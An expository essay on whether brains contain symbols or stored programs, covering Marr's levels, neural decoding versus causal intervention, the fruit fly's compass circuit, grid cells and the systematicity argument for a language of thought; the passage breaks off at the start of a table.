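# Does the brain contain programs or symbols? The evidence from neuroscience, and how far it carries over to artificial neural networks

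## What it would mean to find a program in a brain

Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have long debated whether brains contain symbols or programs. Some researchers explain behaviour by compact mathematical structures in the brain, such as symbols, algorithms or programs. Others hold that neural activity has no such description, or only an approximate one. Both sides use "program" in several ways, so this section starts with three ordinary machines.

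A thermostat switches the heating on when a room gets colder than a set temperature. A pocket calculator adds any two numbers by a procedure built into its circuits. A computer can add the same numbers by the same procedure, but it holds the procedure in memory as a string of instructions, which it reads and carries out. If the instructions are overwritten, the same circuits do something else. All three machines compute in a broad sense, because each turns inputs into outputs according to a rule. Only the computer runs a program in the strict sense, meaning an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs) written as a stored combination of symbols that a system can execute, change and reuse. Historians of computing sometimes use the term more loosely. *The Media of Programming* (Priestley and Haigh, 2019) describes early machines with fixed programs, though it adds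 that every general-purpose computer stores its control information in a medium of some kind.

Someone who saw only the sums could not tell the calculator from the computer. The opposite mistake is to find computation where there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun through four successive temperatures, labelled 0, 1, 0, 1. Under that labelling, the rock matches a NOT gate (a circuit that flips 0 to 1 and 1 to 0) whose output feeds back into its input. Many philosophers conclude from such cases that a match between states is too easy to find to show that a system computes. If the rock were at the first temperature in the evening, it might cool instead, so the labels fit what happened but can't be used to predict what would have happened under other conditions.

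### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim is that the brain contains structure with a compact mathematical description. This is true of a thousand neurons if a few equations capture how they fire together. Such equations wouldn't show that the neurons manipulate symbols, because planetary orbits also have compact equations and nobody thinks planets manipulate symbols.

A stronger claim is that the brain contains symbols. A symbol here is a discrete internal unit that stays the same across contexts and can recombine with others into new wholes, as letters do in words. Recombination also needs binding, the linking of an item to its position or role, so that "dog chases cat" differs from "cat chases dog". Sharp categories in behaviour do not establish any of these properties, because graded neural activity can produce such categories by amplifying differences near a boundary,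 as the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini points out in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*. Examples of sharp categories are an animal either walking or running, and the abrupt boundary a person may perceive along a smooth physical range. Piccinini also complains, with some justice, that writers rarely explain what they mean by "symbol". Some mean any internal representation, others a representation not tied to a particular sense such as sight, others one whose meaning is arbitrary, as with most words, and others a string of digits of the kind a computer handles.

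The strongest claim is that the brain stores programs and executes them. Flexible behaviour alone cannot support this claim. Piccinini distinguishes three kinds of digital system: hardwired ones, whose operations are fixed; plastic ones, which reorganise their own circuits; and program-controlled ones, which follow stored instructions. Brains learn, which largely rules out the hardwired kind. But a person who learns long division may have acquired either something like a stored procedure or altered connections that carry out the division directly, and both would produce the same correct answers.

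### Levels of analysis

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up different descriptions of the same system. The vision scientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three of them, using a supermarket cash register as an example.

A computational-level description explains what a machine does and why. A cash register adds instead of multiplying because the conditions a bill should meet define addition: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price.

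The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents numbers and what procedure it applies to that representation. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Carrying digits from right to left is easy in the first two notations but doesn't work in the third. The remaining level in Marr's scheme is the hardware, which can differ even when the procedure is the same. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the transistors in the cash register.

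These are different questions about the same device. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that the questions are not about things of different sizes, such as an organ and its cells.

An earlier version of the scheme had a fourth level. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) placed "mechanisms" between algorithm and hardware, such as adders, multipliers, and memories that a system searches by address or by content. The mechanisms available affect the choice of algorithm. For example, an engineer computing a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, will use a different algorithm with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers than with a laser and photographic plates. Piccinini restores this level and calls it architecture, meaning the organised parts, such as memory and processors, that allow a system to run a given kind of algorithm.

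This level matters most for the program claim. A stored program needs somewhere to hold instructions and something that retrieves and executes them. If a brain has no parts that play those roles, it runs no programs in the strict sense, even if a program could accurately predict the behavior it produces. Defenders of symbols have sometimes replied that neuroscience concerns only the "implementation" of a theory that psychology has already settled. Piccinini answers that evidence from neurons can count against a theory of thought, because hardware limits the possible architectures and architecture limits the possible algorithms.

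Marr urged extreme caution in inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons. He thought behaviour was a better guide, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. Experiments on perception had persuaded him and the physicist Tomaso Poggio that their first algorithm for depth vision was not the one the brain uses. Piccinini replies that many inner structures can produce the same behaviour. The two points are compatible, because errors and limits rule out many candidate algorithms but seldom leave only one.

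### Versions of the language of thought

The best-known proposal of symbols in the head is the language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor introduced under that name in 1975. It holds that thinking uses internal representations built from parts, as sentences are built from words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives two conditions: simple representations must combine into compound ones, and the meaning of a compound must depend on the meanings and arrangement of its parts. This language need not be English or any other spoken language, and on Fodor's view the thinker cannot observe it by introspection. Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn later argued that thought is too systematic to work any other way.

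Piccinini distinguishes between versions of the hypothesis that make very different claims. The representational version holds that some mental states represent the world in a language-like way, with parts that act as subjects and predicates and combine into simple and then complex sentences. It does not specify how these structures are processed. Piccinini regards this version as established for the neural activity behind speech and inner speech. The computational version adds that the brain processes these structures through some kind of computation.

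The proposal has two versions. In the classical version, which was Fodor's, the computation is digital. The brain would encode its inner words in a finite number of types of state, which it can reliably tell apart and arrange in a definite order, and it would operate on them according to their form. In the nonclassical version, the structures are still language-like, but the brain encodes them in graded, nondigital activity. Piccinini favours the nonclassical version and argues that what we know about neural hardware rules out the classical one.

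A classicist need not believe that the brain stores programs. A weak form of the classical view requires only a digital system, and a moderate form adds processors separate from memory. Only the strong form also requires the processors to execute programs stored in that memory. Evidence for language-like thought is therefore far from enough to show that the brain contains a program.

### What researchers record

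Neurons signal mainly by brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode close to a cell picks up its spikes, and an array of electrodes can follow many cells at once. Two-photon imaging uses a microscope to follow cells that carry a fluorescent marker of their activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual method in people, is much coarser. It measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons.

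If three neurons fire at 12, 0 and 30 spikes per second, the list (12, 0, 30) is a vector that gives the position of a point in a three-dimensional space. With 200 neurons, the list has 200 numbers and the space has 200 dimensions. Population activity is the firing of many neurons at one moment, treated as a single vector. As the firing changes, the point traces a path. Many claims about structure in the brain concern where such points lie and how they move.

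To find out whether population activity carries some piece of information, researchers usually train a decoder. A linear decoder multiplies each neuron's firing rate by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Nx_N + b

Here x₁ to x_N are the firing rates of N neurons, w₁ to w_N are the weights, and b is a constant. For example, the decoder might answer "left" if the score is above zero and "right" otherwise. The researchers choose the weights using one part of the data and test them on the rest. If the decoder's answers are correct more often than chance would predict, left and right are decodable from those neurons.

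### Decoding is weaker than use

Being able to decode left and right from neurons' activity does not show that the neurons represent left and right for the animal. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the inference from decoding to representation the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* gives the retina as a counterexample. A powerful enough decoder could sort photographs into classes from retinal activity, because the retina carries information about the whole visual scene, but sorting photographs is not the retina's function.

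Decoding can even suggest the wrong brain area. Most cells in the human visual area MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half the cells in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. Yet Ritchie and colleagues report that, with fMRI, researchers decode motion more reliably from the primary visual cortex. This is probably because of a bias in how responses there are spread across the tissue, which a decoder can use whether or not the brain does. Decoders also don't distinguish causes from effects. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can’t Do*, notes that classifiers of this type work just as well when they predict causes from effects.

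Some statistics come closer to showing whether the brain uses the information it carries. The analysis toolbox *MINT* includes a measure called intersection information, the part of the neural information about a stimulus that is also information about the animal's choice. This measure improves on plain decoding, but it still rests on correlation. Testing whether activity causes behaviour requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to internal activity or parts.

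*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) showed that how strongly a brain area's activity correlates with a decision can be a poor guide to whether it helps cause that decision. Monkeys watched a moving pattern for about a second, then looked at one of two targets to report its direction. The team recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where firing ramps up or down as if the neurons were adding up evidence. For each neuron, they computed how well its firing tracked the monkey's choice independently of the stimulus, on a scale where 0.5 means no relation. The averages were 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, which, on their own, would suggest that the decision is formed in LIP.

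Then they silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural firing. Silencing MT lowered the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%, and sensitivity recovered when the team moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the silenced cells did not cover. Silencing LIP lowered sensitivity by 3.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The drug had worked in LIP, since the same monkeys chose targets on the affected side less often in a separate task that let them choose freely.

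*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) weakened that evidence against LIP. The experiment silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, and in the first 100 trials all four monkeys made fewer choices towards the side opposite the silenced area. The bias then faded, in most sessions almost completely by 500 trials, although the silenced neurons stayed silent. Other tissue had apparently taken over, so a null result after an intervention may mean only that the brain has compensated. But the new result does not fully restore the older picture of LIP. The monkeys reliably showed a bias against one side, with no consistent loss of sensitivity, and such a bias could also come from partial neglect of one half of the visual field.

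### Four tests

Four tests apply to any claim to have found structure, symbols or a program, whether in a fly, a monkey or an artificial network.

The description, including the rules for matching it to the neurons, has to be much shorter than the data it covers. The warming rock fails this test. Its "computation" is simple only because somebody chose a label for each temperature after the fact, and a longer computation would need a longer list of labels.

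A proposed program should predict behaviour beyond the data used to build it. Errors are especially useful for testing this, as they were for depth vision, and so are new combinations of familiar parts. A theory that an animal recombines symbols should predict which unfamiliar problems the animal will solve and where it will go wrong.

An intervention should confirm that the proposed program is there, preferably by producing a specific predicted result. Suppose an engineer thinks that one component of a calculator holds the carried digit. Destroying the component would disrupt the sums, but so would destroying the battery. Changing the component from 0 to 1 and finding the next column too high by exactly one would be far better evidence. Researchers can read and reset every unit in an artificial network. This is one attraction of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain such a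 network's behaviour by its internal parts and their connections. In brains, researchers can usually read and reset only a small fraction of the cells.

A description of the brain as running a program should also fit better than any rival description. In one experiment, a researcher hides a reward in one of two cups, out of the animal's sight, then shows it that one cup is empty. Some animals go straight to the other cup. The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn and colleagues count such behaviour among the evidence for a language of thought, because it looks like reasoning with "or" and "not". But the animal's choice is compatible with all four mechanisms that Piccinini lists as possible sources of such inferences: an ordinary network that performs a logic-like operation without any language-like representation, nondigital representations that stand for "or" and "not", digital symbols for the same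 words, and a stored set of symbolic instructions.

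## The fruit fly's compass: a circuit that does vector arithmetic

The fruit fly's compass has one of the most complete mathematical descriptions of any brain circuit. It includes a ring of tissue near the centre of the brain, called the ellipsoid body. About fifty cells, called EPG neurons or compass neurons, cover the ring, each taking input from one wedge. At any moment the cells in one stretch of the ring are active and the rest are fairly quiet. Neuroscientists call the active stretch a bump. When the fly turns, the bump moves round the ring, and its position indicates the fly's heading, the direction the fly faces relative to its surroundings.

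### A bump that tracks heading

Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, held each fly's head still under a two-photon microscope while it walked on a ball floating on air. When the fly turned the ball, the image on a curved display around it rotated, as a real scene would appear to. In 15 flies that saw a single bright stripe, one bump of neural activity followed the stripe as it moved around the fly.

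To test whether the bump was just a picture of the stripe, the two researchers showed nine flies a scene with several features, which should have made a picture wider and more complicated. The bump stayed single and about as wide as before (85° on average, against 82°). Two identical stripes on opposite sides also produced a single bump. The offset between bump and scene differed from fly to fly, as if each fly had a working compass with its dial set at an arbitrary angle.

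In 11 flies walking in complete darkness, the bump still followed their turns, though errors built up. When a fly stood still in the dark, the bump kept its place, sometimes for more than 30 seconds. Over 499 such pauses, the difference between the headings it indicated before and after averaged only about 1°, with a standard deviation of about 44°, so the memory is unbiased but rather imprecise.

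### How a ring holds a direction

Theorists had proposed a mechanism for this long before anyone saw the bump. An attractor is a pattern, or a continuous family of patterns, to which a network's activity settles and returns after a disturbance. In a ring attractor, each neuron has a label θ, the heading it stands for. It excites neurons with similar labels and, through inhibitory cells, suppresses the rest. A simple version is:

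drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + f( Σⱼ w(θᵢ − θⱼ) rⱼ + Iᵢ )

Here rᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i, w is the strength of a connection, Iᵢ is input from outside the ring, and f is a function that keeps firing rates from going below zero. The term −rᵢ makes activity fade, and the sum lets active neighbours restore it. When these two effects balance, a bump sustains itself, while inhibition stops a second one from forming.

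The strength w depends only on the difference between two labels, so adding 10° to every label leaves the equation unchanged. If a bump at north is stable, an identical bump at any other heading is therefore stable too. This lets the ring remember a heading in the dark, because the bump stays where it is when no input moves it. It also makes the memory drift, because disturbances to the bump's shape die away but shifts in its position remain.

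Strictly, this argument needs very many neurons, because in a small ring the bump tends to stick at certain positions. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024) showed that a handful of neurons can still hold a heading accurately. According to Neuroscience News' *Fruit Flies’ Small Neuron Network Defies Navigation Theories*, four are enough if the strengths of their connections are carefully tuned.

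When the fly turns, another set of cells, the PEN neurons or shift neurons, moves the heading bump round the ring. They receive the bump and a signal for how fast the fly is turning, and they send their output back to the ring slightly to one side of where their input came from. One group pushes the bump clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and at rest the two balance. During a turn one group becomes more active and excites the compass neurons just ahead of the bump, so the bump moves that way until the turn ends. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (2017) traced this loop and showed how it adds up turns over time. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) calculated from theory the optimal input for moving a bump round a model ring of 25 neurons. The optimum was more input ahead of the bump and less behind it, which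 is close to what the shift neurons' anatomy provides.

### Writing a false heading into the ring

Watching a bump can't show whether the ring maintains it or only copies it from another circuit. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this by making compass neurons sensitive to light. In 13 tethered flies, they used a laser to excite one small part of the ring for about a second. As a new bump formed there, the old one faded. After they turned the laser off, the new bump settled to a normal size, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away.

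The slow drift counts against a rival account in which the neurons merely compete and the strongest wins, because a bump in the dark should then sometimes vanish and reappear far away. The team also used lasers to excite two places at once, holding one spot constant and strengthening the other. Above some threshold, the stronger spot always extinguished the bump at the weaker one, as mutual suppression predicts. Further experiments tested how strong a stimulus must be to make the bump jump, and the results fitted a ring with narrow excitation and broad, even inhibition.

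The textbook picture did not fully hold when tethered flies flew in darkness: the bump persisted but seldom followed their attempts to turn. Kim and colleagues suspect that the tether was the cause, because it deprives the fly of normal feedback from its halteres, the small organs that sense rotation.

Experiments that manipulate the compass circuit provide evidence that the fly uses the bump, which decoding alone can't do. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) reports that stimulating shift neurons while a fly was walking a steady course made the bump jump. The fly typically turned soon afterwards in the direction that would correct the apparent error, and in 40% of trials the turn brought the bump back to where it had been. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (2024), silencing the compass neurons stopped flies from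 performing a task that required them to remember an angle.

### Adding vectors with waves

A fly doesn't always travel the way it faces, because wind can push it sideways. *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation* (Lyu, Abbott and Maimon, 2022) found a group of cells, called hΔB, whose bump follows the fly's direction of travel rather than its heading. When 13 tethered flying flies saw a field of moving dots that simulated drift in six directions, the angle between the heading bump and the hΔB bump matched the angle of the simulated drift. A parallel study, *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space* (Lu, Behbahani and colleagues, 2022), found the same signal in walking flies.

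To produce this signal the fly's brain adds vectors, which are arrows with a length and an angle. It represents each vector as a wave of activity across a row of neurons. The height of the wave is the vector's length, and the position of its peak is the vector's angle. So for a vector of length A at angle α, the neuron with label θ carries the value A cos(θ − α). A standard identity splits this into two parts:

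A cos(θ − α) = (A cos α) cos θ + (A sin α) sin θ

The two brackets are the vector's coordinates: how far it reaches along the 0° axis and how far along the 90° axis. Now add the wave for a second vector, of length B at angle β:

(A cos α + B cos β) cos θ + (A sin α + B sin β) sin θ

Each bracket is now the sum of two coordinates, so the two vectors have been added. The result is again a single wave, whose height is the length of the summed vector and whose peak is at the vector's angle. Each neuron only has to add the two numbers it receives.

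For example, take a vector of length 3 at 0° and one of length 4 at 90°. The total is 3 cos θ + 4 sin θ, which equals 5 cos(θ − 53.1°), because 3² + 4² = 5² and the tangent of 53.1° is 4/3. Four neurons out of a row of eight would carry these values:

| Neuron's label | First wave | Second wave | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 45° | 2.12 | 2.83 | 4.95 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
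| 135° | −2.12 | 2.83 | 0.71 |

The other four neurons, opposite these, have the same values with the sign reversed. The wave through the sums peaks at 53°, although no neuron is labeled 53°. Real neurons can't fire at negative rates, but adding the same background rate to every neuron solves this by raising the whole wave without moving its peak.

### Four arrows in a fly

The fly's circuit adds four such waves, which come from 40 PFNd cells and 20 PFNv cells. Each type is split between the left and right sides of the brain, making four groups, and each group has its own wave-shaped copy of the heading bump. The wiring shifts the copies so that the PFNd waves point about 45° to the left and right of the heading, and the PFNv waves about 135° to either side.

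The height of each wave depends on how fast the fly is moving along that wave's direction. In electrical recordings from 14 PFNd cells, Lu and colleagues found that firing rose with speed in the cell's preferred direction of movement, and rose more steeply when the fly also faced the cell's preferred heading. So the cells roughly multiply a movement signal by a heading signal. The hΔB cells then sum the results.

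Suppose a fly faces north while the wind carries it due east. The arrows pointing north-east and south-east each have a length of 0.71 times the fly's speed (the cosine of 45°), and the other two have zero length. Their sum points due east, and its length equals the fly's speed. If the fly then turns to face east and is still carried to its right, all four arrows rotate with the heading bump, so the sum points south. The circuit converts the fly's direction of travel relative to its body into a direction relative to the world.

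Two arrows would not be enough to cover every direction, because the height of a wave can't be negative. Arrows to the front left and front right can only add up to an arrow between them, in the quarter circle ahead. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* describes how the wiring overcomes this limit. Cells like hΔB take in signals at one place and their axons send them out half the width of the structure away, which rotates the vector by 180°. PFNv cells connect to the input end of the hΔB cells, so their arrows point backwards.

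The real circuit is a bit less regular than the diagram. Lu and colleagues measured preferred directions of 31° and 137° rather than 45° and 135°, though Lyu and colleagues find that the method tolerates axes that aren't at right angles. Lyu and colleagues also assume that PFNd cells act mainly through their connections to the output end of hΔB cells, but in Lu and colleagues' model, treating the two ends differently made the result worse.

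The theory's predictions have held up well. Lyu and colleagues took the measured heights of the four waves, shifted them by the theoretical angles and added them. The sum closely matched the measured position of the hΔB bump, with no adjustable parameters. They then altered the arrows one pair at a time, reading the result from a neighbouring cell type whose bump also follows travel direction. Weakening the backward arrows kept the travel bump closer to the heading bump. Strengthening the backward arrows or weakening the forward ones flipped the travel bump by about 180°. Each manipulation produced the particular error that the theory predicts, as with the calculator's carried digit. About 70% of the flies flew too poorly to use in these flight experiments, so the results come from a select group.

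The evidence that the circuit represents a full vector, with speed as well as direction, is weaker. The hΔB bump grew with speed mainly when the simulated movement was forwards. In a behavioural test, Lu and colleagues let flies walk in a dark circular channel and activated their sugar-sensing neurons whenever they entered one zone. After the stimulation ended, normal flies came back and searched around that zone. Flies with altered PFNd cells also searched, but often in the wrong place, as they would if they had lost track of how far they had walked.

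### What the wiring map adds

The fly's connectome, the complete map of connections between its neurons, lets researchers check whether the ring exists in the wiring. *Graph embeddings for identifying symmetries in Connectomes* (2025) shows that an unsorted table of connections between compass neurons and shift neurons has no visible ring pattern. Sorting the table by cell type reveals some structure, but the ring appears only when the neurons of each type are also ordered by preferred direction.

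The warming rock objection, that a pattern can come from well-chosen labels, is weaker here because each neuron gets a single label and the labels can be tested on other data. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) assigned angles to compass neurons using only their connections with shift neurons. It then examined a separate inhibitory pathway that had not been used to choose the angles. Inhibition was strongest between neurons on opposite sides of the ring and weakest between neighbours, as the theory requires.

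The map leaves out how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) built artificial networks using the wiring of four flies and trained them to remember a heading by adjusting the responsiveness of the neurons or cell types. Nearly all the networks succeeded, with errors of 0.3° to 1.6°, and most formed ring attractors. Changing all the connection strengths by 1% raised the errors to between 10° and 28°. Moving a trained network's settings to another fly's wiring produced an error close to 90°, which is what guessing would give. Using a different method to detect synapses in the same fly changed the measured wiring about four-fifths as much as switching to the most similar other fly.

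A living compass seems unlikely to depend on such fine tuning. Training the networks with noise made them more robust, but at the highest noise level their ordinary error rose to 21°. The fly's compass may well have a similar trade-off between robustness and accuracy, given that its bump drifts in the dark. If so, "ring attractor" describes the fly only approximately. The wiring supports the general design but doesn't determine the exact parameter values, and whole-brain simulations that start from a fly connectome also have to supply these values.

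It is also uncertain how special the real wiring is. Yad and Nabila describe an earlier experiment in which a network with the real wiring beat 24 of 30 networks whose connections were shuffled without changing each neuron's number of partners, but that result could easily be due to chance.

### A doughnut in the mammalian brain

Mammals have a two-dimensional counterpart to the ring. Grid cells, in the medial entorhinal cortex, each fire at many places in a room, and those places form a hexagonal lattice. Cells in one group, or module, share the same spacing. If a rat walks one full spacing along either of two lattice directions, the module's activity returns to its starting pattern. The module's activity patterns therefore form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which loops back on itself in two independent directions.

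In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (2022), Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues recorded hundreds of grid cells at once in rats and found that a module's activity does lie on a torus. This shape exists only in the space of possible firing patterns, not in the physical arrangement of the cells. Cells kept their places on the torus from one environment to another and during sleep, which suggests that the network's own connections produce the shape. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports the same shape in head-fixed mice running on a wheel.

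This case is less secure than the fly's. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* that rhythmic activity in the network is key to making the torus appear, so the torus alone is not clear evidence of how the cells are wired. Nobody has a connection map of these cells to compare with the fly's.

### A calculator rather than a computer

The compass is excellent evidence for the weakest of the claims about structure in the brain, that some neural activity has a compact mathematical description. A few equations and one angle per neuron describe the behaviour of many cells. The equations also predict new measurements and the effects of interventions, and the evidence favours the ring model over at least one specific alternative.

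The circuit is not evidence that brains contain symbols. It does not represent headings as discrete units, because a bump can sit anywhere on the ring. The sum also does not preserve the vectors that were added, whereas "dog chases cat" still contains "dog". A vector of length 5 at 53° could have come from vectors of length 3 and 4 at right angles or from infinitely many other pairs, and the hΔB bump would be the same for all of them.

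The circuit also doesn't run a program. It adds vectors because of where its axons end, much as a pocket calculator's procedure is built into its circuits. To compute something else, the fly would need different connections. Lyu and colleagues point out that the fly has hundreds of other PFN cells, which might convert other directions by the same method. If so, the fly would have more circuits that add vectors, but still no stored instructions.

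### Inborn circuits and learned thought

The rest of cognition will probably be harder to read than the compass. The compass appears to be inherited, because *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* (2026) found cells of nearly identical shape in six insect species. Evolution has therefore had a very long time to refine a circuit for one job. Researchers also knew in advance to look for a circle, because headings form one, whereas nobody knows what shape to expect for a chess plan or the word "or".

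A circuit's mathematics can be simple even when its anatomy, unlike the fly's, doesn't reveal it. Bernstein Network (2026) reports that three compass rings in zebrafish lie intermingled on a single anatomical scaffold and "behave just like the fly circuit". Researchers could tell the rings apart only by how their cells responded to heading and turning. The activity of grid cells also forms a torus, though the cells aren't physically arranged in one.

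Part of the compass changes with experience. The Transmitter's *Completely new learning mechanism drives navigation in fruit flies* (2026) reports that when a compass neuron and a cell responding to a landmark are active together, a third type of cell releases the chemical octopamine onto the visual inputs. The octopamine changes the connection between the first two cells, which links the bump to the landmark. A fly in a new place can learn which heading goes with which landmark, but the ring and the vector addition stay the same, so it isn't learning a procedure the way a child learns long division.

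## The argument that systematic thought needs symbols

The main argument for mental symbols comes from philosophy. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The two thoughts have the same parts, so a brain that only added up one pattern of activity per part, as the fly's compass adds vectors, would get the same total for both. Jerry Fodor concluded that brains build thoughts from symbols.

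### Endless thoughts from a finite brain

Fodor's first version of the argument, from 1975, rested on a lack of rivals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out roughly like this:

1. The only remotely plausible theories of thinking treat it as computation.
2. Computation needs a medium of representation, and a language-like one.
3. A remotely plausible theory is better than no theory.
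4. So psychologists are provisionally committed to a language of thought.

The second premise came under pressure in the 1980s from connectionists, researchers who model the mind with artificial neural networks. Their networks consisted of simple units joined by weighted connections, and they computed without anything resembling a sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), replied with arguments that did not depend on a lack of rivals. One concerns productivity, the capacity to have endlessly many different thoughts:

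1. A person can, in principle, think endlessly many different thoughts.
2. A brain is finite, so it can't hold a ready-made representation for each of them.
3. A finite system can produce endlessly many representations only by combining a limited stock of parts, with the meaning of each whole depending on its parts and their arrangement.
4. So mental representations are built from parts in this way.

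The first premise is the weak point, since everyone has only a finite number of thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited memory and attention. People can handle longer sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper, and Fodor and Pylyshyn take this as evidence that the underlying knowledge has no fixed limit. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland answered with the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. But people easily follow a sentence about a dog that chased a cat that ate a rat that lived in a house, although it also puts one clause inside another. Fodor and Pylyshyn left this dispute unsettled and relied mainly on an argument that doesn't require thought to be unlimited.

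### Whoever can think one thought can think its neighbours

A tourist can memorise the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this feature of language systematicity, and they argue that thought has it too:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John, and the same goes for countless other pairs.
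2. If each thought were a single unit with no parts, a mind could easily have one of the pair and lack the other.
3. If the two thoughts are built from the same parts, and each part means the same in both, the ability to think one brings the ability to think the other.
4. No other good explanation is available.
5. So mental representations are probably built from reusable parts.

They expect the same of animals. It would be very odd if an animal could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. The ability to make one inference also seems to come with the ability to make similar ones. Anyone who can infer "John went to the store" from a sentence listing John among two or four people who went can also infer it from one listing him among three.

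A connectionist could respond by always building networks with both units of every pair. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that this merely stipulates systematicity, whereas a theory should explain why only systematic minds occur in nature.

Another response is to represent a thought as a set of features, such as "John as agent", "loves" and "Mary as patient". This distinguishes "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". But it fails when someone also believes that Bill hates Sally, because the combined set contains two agents, two patients, a loving and a hating, but doesn't record who loves whom. This is called the binding problem. More specific features, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", would solve it, but the brain would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences.

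### The dilemma for neural networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a network without representations built from parts cannot explain systematicity. A network that has such representations, and processes them according to their structure, is on their view a symbol system made of units and connections. It would explain how the brain implements thought, as transistors explain how a calculator implements addition, but the psychology would still be about symbols. *Systematicity redux* challenges connectionists to explain systematicity with a network that does not implement a language of thought.

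On this view, we can infer very little about whether brains use symbols from the fact that they are networks of neurons. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a VAX, a common computer of the time, is also a network of elements that switch when their input passes a threshold, but it is an ordinary digital computer at the level where it handles representations.

Even if this argument is correct, it does not show that the brain stores programs. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a symbol-processing machine can have its whole program wired in, and that only the data structures it transforms must consist of explicit symbols. Such a machine would be more like a pocket calculator than a stored-program computer.

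### What connectionists answered

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that the dilemma rests on a false picture of connectionism, because connectionists had often tried to put structured representations into networks. The most discussed attempts came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. In 1987 he suggested that if you take a network's pattern for "cup with coffee" and remove what it shares with "cup without coffee", the remainder represents coffee, with features such as hot liquid and a burnt smell. Starting from a can of coffee or a coffee tree would leave a somewhat different remainder, but Smolensky thought the versions had enough of a family resemblance to play similar roles in thinking. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that only parts that stay identical in every context can explain systematicity.

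Smolensky's later method, the tensor product, meets that demand more closely. It gives every item a vector and every role a vector, multiplies each item by its role, and adds the results:

John loves Mary = John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient

The symbol ⊗ means that every number in one vector multiplies every number in the other. (The verb is left out here for simplicity.) Suppose John is (1, 3), Mary is (2, 2), the agent role is (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role is (0.8, −0.6). Four units then carry these values:

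| Thought | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 2.2 | −0.4 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Mary loves John | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 | −0.2 |

The two thoughts now have different patterns, and the network can recover who did what. It finds the agent in the first row by multiplying the values of units 1 and 2 by 0.6 and 0.8 and adding the results, which gives 1. The same calculation for units 3 and 4 gives 3. The result, (1, 3), is John's vector, although no unit stands for John and his vector appears nowhere in the row.

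Defenders of classical symbols therefore say that the method only simulates structure, since the original parts don't survive in the whole. This objection seems rather weak if other parts of the system can extract John's vector whenever they need it. It is stronger if the system never extracts the vector and works only on the blended pattern, because the vector would then have no effect of its own. Researchers have to look inside a system to find out which is the case.

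Maps also cast doubt on the premise that no other explanation is available. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson observe that maps are systematic too, since a map that can show Boston north of New York can also show New York north of Boston. Maps have no smallest units corresponding to words, so thought could be systematic without being like a language. But it is hard to see how a map would represent "or", "not" or "loves", so this objection probably limits the argument more than it defeats it.

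### Six marks of a language of thought

The best-known recent defence, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum's *The best game in town* (2023), mostly leaves systematicity aside. They list six properties of a language-like format and look for them in perception, in animals and infants, and in fast, automatic judgement, because spoken language plays little part in these areas.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
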